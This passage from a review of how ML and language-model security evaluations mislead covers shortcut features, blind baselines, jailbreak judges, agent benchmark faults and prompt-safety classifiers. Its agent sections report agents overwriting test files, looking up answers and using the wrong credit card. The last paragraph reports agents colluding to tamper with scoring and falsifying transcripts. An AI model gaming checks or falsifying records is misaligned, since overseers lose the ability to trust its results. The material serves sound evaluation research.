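Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a spurious classifier, people who had not been warned gave a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations raised doubts but did not lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw concept scores.

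An explanation can also highlight a feature without making clear why it matters. Arp and colleagues scored tokens by their influence on VulDeePecker, a network for finding security flaws in code. An opening bracket was among the ten most important tokens in 61.1% of the fragments, although brackets are common in both safe and unsafe code. They took this as a sign that the network relied on quirks of the dataset, but found the explanations hard to interpret.

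Newer tools, such as sparse autoencoders, still don't find spurious features reliably. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name, so the tester doesn't have to choose which concepts to look for beforehand. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they show promise when data are scarce or corrupted, especially if the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on out-of-distribution data.

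### Changing the suspected feature

An intervention test changes or removes a feature and measures the effect on the model's answers. In the experiment on identifying programmers described earlier, removing unused template code from only the test files showed how heavily the trained models relied on it. Retraining the models with that code removed from the training files as well showed how well they could identify programmers without it.

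A simple packet count had beaten Kitsune, the intrusion detector, on a recording of the Mirai malware. Jacobs and colleagues followed this up with an intervention, spreading the malware's scanning packets over a longer time so that traffic volume rose less. Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of harmless traffic, which confirmed that it depended on volume. But the scores of some harmless packets jumped, probably because Kitsune's features combine many packets. Since an edit can affect more than the suspected feature, one safeguard is to make an equally large edit to something irrelevant and compare the effects.

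An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the model may never have used the feature or may have found a substitute. One intrusion detector reads 4,480 bits from packet headers. The decision tree Trustee extracted from it relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that differed between attacks and harmless traffic because the attacks came from outside the recorded network. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent features one after another, retraining each time, until only one header field was left. The F1 score was still 99%, so the dataset contained many shortcuts. On real traffic from a university campus, the original detector caught none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

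*UNMASK* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, starts with a cheaper check on existing examples. Suppose a classifier of film reviews seems to treat a certain director's name as a sign of praise. UNMASK looks at reviews that contain the name but are negative, and computes

r = P(model answers "positive" | name present, review negative)

One test for whether a name is a spurious feature compares the model's error rate on negative reviews that contain the name with its error rate on negative reviews that don't. If the model labels as positive 40 of 200 negative reviews that contain the name, but only 100 of 2,000 that don't, the error rates are 20% and 5%. That difference is about eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

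There could still be another reason, such as milder criticism in reviews that name the director, so UNMASK then edits the texts and checks whether the answers change. The first check also requires counterexamples. If every review that named the director were positive, the tester would have nothing to count and would have to go straight to editing.

### Searching for groups of errors

Slice discovery searches for groups of inputs, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors. The tester doesn't have to suggest a feature first. If the road-sign classifier relies on the concrete barrier, its errors should include many photographs of speed-limit signs without a barrier, and the search may group them together.

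Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Represent each input as a list of numbers, using a model trained to give an image and a matching description similar numbers.
2. Group inputs that have similar numbers, correct labels and model answers.
3. Use the shared representation to find a description of each group in words.

Domino searches for slices, which are groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly. In tests on 1,235 cases with a known slice, using photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, it found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The slices came from rare subgroups, spurious correlations or wrong labels. Because Domino missed most of them, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no such slice.

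A reported slice may not be a real weakness. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had 15 computer-science students examine slices from an object-recognition model with no planted errors. Each student saw the top 20 images of a slice and described the group on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

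| Source of the images | Share of descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the others had too few matching images.

Students' descriptions of coherent-looking slices were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the methods select errors. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 giraffes standing behind trees. A method that returns the ten failures will make trees look like the problem, although 90% accuracy may be normal for giraffes. The three students who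 saw each slice also rarely interpreted it the same way, with all three agreeing on its meaning for only 25% of slices.

Newer methods do better on benchmarks. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports higher precision than Domino on 886 public test cases. But the usual score, Precision@10, doesn't measure how many of the reported slices are real. As *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines it, the score takes the reported slice that best matches each known slice and counts how many of its top ten images belong to the known slice. A method that returned 20 slices, 19 of them meaningless, would score 90% on a known slice if nine of the top ten images in the remaining slice belonged to it. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that there is no standard evaluation process and that real error slices have no ground truth to compare with.

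Slice discovery also depends on errors in the available data, and a spurious feature that always matches the label there causes none. In CICIDS2017, the intrusion-detection dataset, the attackers exploiting Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks a server's memory, never closed the connection between messages. A detector trained on it caught every Heartbleed attack in the test set, so there was no group of errors to find. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the detector missed all of them.

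### Denying a baseline the information it needs

A blind baseline is a model or rule that lacks the information the task requires. If it still does better than guessing, something else in the dataset reveals the answer. The rule that ranked patients by hospital without using their X-rays is one example. For road signs, a tester could cut the sign out of each photograph and train a classifier on what remains.

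*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) applied this idea to a line of research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. People want to use these attacks to detect copyrighted material in training data, find test questions that a model has already seen, or check that a model has "unlearned" something.

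To evaluate a membership inference attack, researchers need examples that were in the model's training data (members) and examples that were not (non-members). Ideally, they split one dataset at random and train a model on one part. For large models trained by someone else, they often have no held-out part, so they collect non-members afterwards and try to make them resemble the members.

Das and colleagues examined eight datasets built this way. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A simple rule that doesn't use the model being tested labels a text a member if all the dates in it are before 2023. With 5% of non-members mislabeled as members, this rule found 52.3% of members, while the best published attack found 43.2%.

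A second method used a classifier trained on the words in 80% of the texts and tested on the rest. It found 94.7% of members. A third method picked out short sequences of words or characters that were much more common among members. On every dataset, at least one blind method beat the best published result.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method | What gave members away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
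| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% | Dates and vocabulary |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0% | 91.4% | Vocabulary |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6% | 79.9% | Vocabulary |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5% | 75.3% | Vocabulary |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of the cited papers |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% | Changing research topics |
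| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% | Characters lost in translation |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% | Formatting of the preface |

Some of these datasets came from careful attempts to remove differences. For LAION-MI, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English, and images were selected so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so a caption that contained one had to belong to a member. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website changed its links from ".htm" to ".html" between the two rounds of collection, so a book's link revealed when the site had added it.

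The word classifier was trained on labelled members and non-members, which may have given it an advantage. The date rule didn't need this training, and it also beat the attacks on WikiMIA. Some of the other margins are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild two datasets that were not public. Still, a blind method that does better than guessing is enough to expose a flaw in a dataset, even if it doesn't beat an attack.

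An attack that scores lower than a good date rule could still be detecting real traces of training. But its score on these datasets can't show that it is, so the score isn't evidence that a company trained on a particular book.

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split the data at random, and applying any later filter equally to both parts. Even then, it is worth running a blind baseline, which does not query the model. *Leak It* (2026) found that on MIMIR, which has such a split, dates were almost useless, but a word classifier had an AUROC of 64.6%, higher than either of the two methods that queried the model.

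A dataset can have faults even if a blind baseline fails on it. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent benchmarks it tested, but judged LAION-MI mostly unaffected, even though Das and colleagues had found a clear leak there. The results probably differ because *FiMMIA* used an average over all thresholds, whereas Das and colleagues looked for the few captions that were easy to classify.

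A tester who can't remove such differences may be able to subtract their effect. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a second model that was not trained on any of the data. If the test is right 70% of the time with the first model and 62% with the second, only the extra eight percentage points count as evidence that the first model was trained on the data.

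Blind baselines also expose flaws in tests of models that answer questions about images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a model on part of a benchmark's text, without the images, and tests it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, training helped little, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. A tester should therefore try a strong general model as well as a trained baseline. In *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a classifier that saw only the questions had an AUROC of 100% on one set of questions meant to be unanswerable from the image, because the designers had created them by removing answer options or using standard templates.

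### A procedure for checking a dataset

These methods can be combined in the following order:

1. Compare where the examples in each class come from, when people collected them and how they stored them. This catches obvious differences in collection, such as the missing Ethernet headers.
2. Run several blind baselines, including a simple classifier and a strong general model. These catch dates, formatting and wording that reveal the label, even if nobody suspected them.
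3. Train the intended model, explain its answers, and show the explanations to someone who knows the data. This can catch visible shortcuts within the information that the baselines couldn't use.
4. Change each suspected feature, first alone and then together with likely substitutes. This catches false alarms from the explanations and shows whether the model has other shortcuts to fall back on.
5. Run slice discovery and check each reported group on new examples. This can catch weaknesses that nobody thought to test, as long as the data contain some of the resulting errors.
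6. Test the model on data from another source, or on newly made examples that break the suspected pattern. This catches features with no exceptions in the original dataset, such as the open connections in the Heartbleed attacks.

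## Which lessons carry over to language models

Most of the tests described so far assume a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of answers. A language model writes free text in reply to almost any request, so a tester often has no correct answer to compare the reply with. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that this has made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr helped to break many image-classifier defences, and the paper describes even the simpler problem of defending those classifiers as largely unsolved.

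### No definition of harm and no budget

An attack on the road-sign classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within the allowed limit and the model mislabels the image. A program can check both conditions. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. No program can check for harm in the same way, because "harmful" has no formal definition. A response may repeat harmful text that the user supplied, which reveals no new weakness. It may also contain instructions that look dangerous but wouldn't work, and Rando and colleagues note that people who aren't experts struggle to tell whether they would.

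Image tests need a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, because a large enough change alters the correct label. A language model should never produce certain content, whatever the input, so there is no similar reason to limit what the attacker writes. Researchers usually set no limit, and some also let the attacker retrain the model.

Testers also can't check an attack by removing its limits and confirming that it always succeeds. A language model could in principle refuse every harmful request, so when an unlimited attack fails, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

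Some tasks have also become vaguer. Machine unlearning once meant removing the influence of a single training example, and exact methods for this exist. For a language model, it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and the boundary between the two is unclear.

These difficulties don't affect every area equally. Rando and colleagues check six research areas for seven difficulties and find all seven in research on tampered training data, but only three in membership inference. They also acknowledge that an attack's success can be easy to measure when an AI agent acts for a user, since a program can check whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have.

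### Weak search

PGD is hard to apply to language models. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, which can't change by small amounts, and nobody has a formula for harm that could serve as the loss. Researchers instead optimise a stand-in goal. Rando and colleagues describe this optimisation as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and they report that people find stronger attacks than software does.

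A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. However, most of the evidence for this part of the argument dates from 2023 and 2024. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks that involve trial and error, so automatic search for attacks may now be considerably stronger.

Verification and randomized smoothing can prove robustness, but they are also hard to transfer because they require an agreed limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Developers can train a model on known attacks, but that doesn't guarantee robustness against new ones.

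The need to test defences with adaptive attacks carries over directly to language models. A 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, cited in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested twelve published defences and found most of them far weaker against adaptive attacks than first reported.

### Judges that make mistakes

Tests of language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Since people can't read every response, researchers often use a second language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that this is circular, because it relies on another model to identify harm without defining it. It can also favour defences that filter responses with a model similar to the judge. The two models will tend to miss the same harmful responses, so the defence will get a nearly perfect score.

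*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to 100 harmful requests. The responses came from four language models and five attack methods. People rated each response from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the study counted 3 or more as harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, although earlier studies had found that judges agreed closely with people. The study attributes this to distribution shift. Developers had validated the judges on more ordinary responses, but attacks produce strange text. Each model also has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others.

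To save effort, people labelled only the responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result doesn't apply to all responses. The labelled set left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the judges' accuracy over all responses would be much higher. But a success rate counts flagged responses, so errors among them matter most.

Errors also accumulate when a tester collects many responses to each request and counts the attack as successful if a judge flags any of them. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If a request produces 100 harmless responses, the chance that the judge flags at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

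*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. If a test reports 60% and the precision is 40%, the corrected rate is 24%. This removes false successes but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed. The study also provides a set of requests whose responses are easier to judge. This set makes scores more reliable but leaves out the subjects where judges most need checking.

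A judge can also miss a harmful response because of its style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that restyling the responses in a dataset raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful ones that a judge missed.

Simple scoring rules can fail just as badly. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored responses by searching for common refusal phrases. Two versions of Meta's Llama model seemed to differ greatly, with attack success rates of 16.8% and 40.8%. The rule recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successes. The second model's 250 responses included 49 such refusals, and counting them correctly would by itself lower its rate to 21.2%. When a language model judged the responses instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. These figures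 are also provisional, because nobody had checked the judge against human labels and most of the responses it counted as harmful were only partly harmful.

These differences make it risky to compare success rates from separate papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on measurements that are not comparable or do not measure what they are supposed to.

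A test isn't repeatable if the tested system changes, even with a perfect judge. Companies often update their models without announcing it, and a commercial product may combine a model with filters that outsiders can't see. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly for this reason.

### Four opposing views

The first of four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems are harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. This explanation is good and fits the complaint of Evtimov and colleagues that most real attackers don't work by making small pixel changes. But it doesn't make the real problems any easier to measure. A restricted test, such as one that allows only small edits to a sentence, would at least set an upper limit on robustness against attackers who can make those edits and others, as small-change tests do for images.

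A second view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because an image classifier has to keep giving the right label, while a language model only has to avoid certain content in every context. Some researchers try to detect such content in the network's internal activity and block it. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that similar methods for detecting adversarial images eventually failed. Their reply is convincing for dangerous knowledge, but less so for narrow rules, such as never making a payment without the user's confirmation, which ordinary software outside the model can enforce.

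Others think that several imperfect safeguards may together make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test systems that are complex and kept secret. A company may have greatly reduced the number of harmful responses without outsiders being able to confirm how many remain.

The last view is that progress is already happening, since newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be generally true, but distinguish average failures from the worst case. If the failure rate falls from one attempt in 100 to one in 10,000, ordinary users see far fewer failures, but someone who can make 50,000 independent attempts will still almost certainly succeed. The paper's subtitle is nevertheless stronger than its argument supports, because if researchers can't measure worst-case robustness reliably,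 they can't show whether it has improved. The paper's strongest evidence is that most models still produce harmful content under attack, since a genuine success proves that a model is vulnerable.

Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A paper that aims to expose a vulnerability can use an imprecise definition of harm if the danger is clear. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, so that researchers can compare results and build on them.

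### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how often research on language models and security has such weaknesses. The team includes Daniel Arp, who led the earlier review of 30 machine-learning security papers. They searched eight leading security and software-engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and found 72 papers in which a language model was essential. Some studied the security of language models, while others used them for tasks such as finding flaws in code.

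Two of the 15 reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed their assessments. A larger group settled 25 of the 648 decisions. The table shows how many papers had each pitfall and how many of those discussed it.

| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly or probably present | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: training data come from the internet without safety checks | 3 | 17 | 0 |
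| Label inaccuracy: a language model supplies labels that nobody validates | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Data leakage: the training data include test data or other information unavailable in practice | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Model collapse: a model trains on the output of other language models | 10 | Not stated | 0 |
| Spurious correlations: the model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Context truncation: inputs are too long for the model, so part of each is cut off | 14 | 10 | 10 |
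| Prompt sensitivity: one fixed or inadequate prompt determines the results | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy: conclusions extend to models that nobody tested | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity: the paper doesn't identify the exact model | 53 | 9 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. The first result depends heavily on model ambiguity, which affected 62 of the 72 papers. Naming the exact model version would often fix it. Many of the other cases are inferences. For 27 papers, the reviewers considered data leakage likely without direct evidence, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some judgements were debatable.

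### What the pitfalls did to results

Evertz and colleagues tested how much some of the pitfalls matter. For model ambiguity, they repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, without giving the version. One version of GPT-4 was 88.7% accurate and found 82% of the hateful posts. A later version was 77.2% accurate and found 41%. The later version applied a stricter definition of hate, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more hateful posts.

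Security results also varied between versions of the same model. In a test of 1,000 attempts to make a model reveal a secret, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it 4.6% of the time and another 16.1%. For downloadable models, the result also depended on quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. CodeLlama revealed the secret in 18.2% of attempts at full precision and 69.5% with two bits per weight, while Llama 2's rate fell from 6.1% to 1.6%. A tester who checks only the full-precision model therefore can't predict how a quantized copy will behave.

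To measure the effect of data leakage, the team trained a model to find security flaws in code and added some of the test examples to its training data. Leaking 20% of them raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the gain grew almost linearly with further leakage. Memorisation would produce a similar pattern. With 20% leakage, a model that classified all the leaked examples and half of the others correctly would go from 50% to 60% accuracy.

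They then looked for real leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o. They gave each model the first half of 100 code functions and 100 developers' notes from one of these datasets, PrimeVul, and asked it to complete them. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the data were absent from training, since a model can learn from an example without being able to recite it. The result also suggests that some of the 27 "likely" cases in the review may not be real.

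The third experiment examined the limit on how much code a model can read at once. About 49% of the functions with security flaws were longer than 512 tokens, although the share ranged from 42% to 65% between datasets. Eight of the 15 papers on finding flaws used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens. VulDeePecker also cut code short. Evertz and colleagues didn't measure how often the missing part contained the flaw, so we don't know how many of these functions became impossible to classify. Models that accept longer inputs largely avoid the problem, but they may still miss a flaw that depends on code outside the function.

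Finally, they trained a small code-writing model on its own output for ten generations. Its code became steadily less predictable to the original model, and the variation between samples grew. These changes show that the model drifted, but they don't directly measure how much worse its code became. Each generation trained only on the previous generation's output, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers mix in human-written code.

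Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact version of a model and when they used it, check a sample of automatic labels by hand, and prefer test data created after the model's training ended. They also warn against treating their advice as a fixed checklist. The 2019 guidelines on testing image classifiers include a similar warning.

### A safety classifier that could recognise its datasets

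Companies use classifiers to flag malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 99.6%. When the study left one collection at a time out of training and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC fell to 91.2%, which is the 8.4-point drop mentioned earlier. With three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

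Performance on individual collections was even less predictable. The Llama-based classifier caught only 43% of the harmful requests in one collection. In another, it caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts, while a classifier based on a small Qwen model caught none.

Most of the collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. One, for example, consisted of ordinary office emails. A classifier could therefore label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts contained enough information to do this.

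To find out whether the safety classifier used such cues, the study measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single collection. If w is the weight of a feature with all collections and wᵢ is its weight without collection i, the feature's retention is

r = min over i of wᵢ / w

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one collection is missing has a retention of 5%, so it is probably more related to that collection than to malicious prompts. With a threshold of 50%, the study classed 14 of the 50 most important features (28%) as shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma. With other thresholds, the share for Llama ranged from 14% to 56%.

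This is good evidence that the classifiers had learned dataset artefacts, but not that the artefacts caused the whole drop. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and the study does not claim that they caused the gap. Other features may have taken their place, as happened when Jacobs and colleagues removed one shortcut after another from an intrusion detector. A new collection may also contain kinds of malicious prompts that the classifier has never seen, which would lower its score even if it had learned no shortcuts.

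Leaving whole datasets out of training is an easy test that carries over well from research on distribution shift. It doesn't replace an adaptive attack, because the prompts in the held-out dataset were not written to evade the classifier being tested.

### Finding faults in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. A benchmark typically checks only the final result, which a program can score. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish problems with the task from problems with the scoring method. A task is valid if completing it requires the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. A scoring method is valid if it passes only agents that have completed the task.

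They turned these ideas into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for a simulated airline. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, and the agent passes such a task if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing, in effect a blind baseline, therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% reported for an agent based on GPT-4o.

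The checklist also helped to find these faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents could overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests varied the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, cybersecurity | Scoring looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
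| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

A checklist can only cover faults someone has thought of. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reading the transcripts, which record an agent's instructions, actions and results, and often its reasoning. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout use language models to search large numbers of transcripts.

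They tried this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench with 13 agents. Their score, pass^5, estimates the probability that an agent succeeds five times in a row on the same task. For an agent with c successes in n runs of a task, it is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has an ordinary success rate of 75% but a pass^5 of 6/56, or 11%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

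Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models compare the transcripts with the official answers, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

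Zhu and colleagues had found τ-bench's scores too high, while Kirgis and colleagues found them too low. Both can be right, because they found different faults. The rise from 20.8% to 40.0% after excluding 25 tasks implies that agents averaged only 1.6% on those tasks. Starting with tasks that nearly every agent fails is a good way to find faults that lower scores, but it can easily miss tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. If any such tasks remain among the other 25, even 40.0% is too high.

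Transcripts also show behaviour that a score leaves out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used them to find agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. The transcripts also exposed a major bug in the software that ran agents on τ-bench, after the team had spent a significant amount on tests. When a transcript shows cheating, Kirgis and colleagues advise checking whether the agent passed, because cheating in a failed run doesn't inflate the score.

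Transcript review can be criticised for again relying on language models as judges, with all their faults. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that even imperfect review provides information that scores can't. Their reply is reasonable for concrete behaviour, such as opening a file of answers, but less reassuring for questions of harm or intent, given how badly judges did on unusual responses. They also recommend comparing the judge's labels with human ones on transcripts that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

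The system being tested can itself be the adversary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents under test had worked together to fool or tamper with the scoring and had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Reviewers who rely on transcripts therefore can't assume that the record is accurate.
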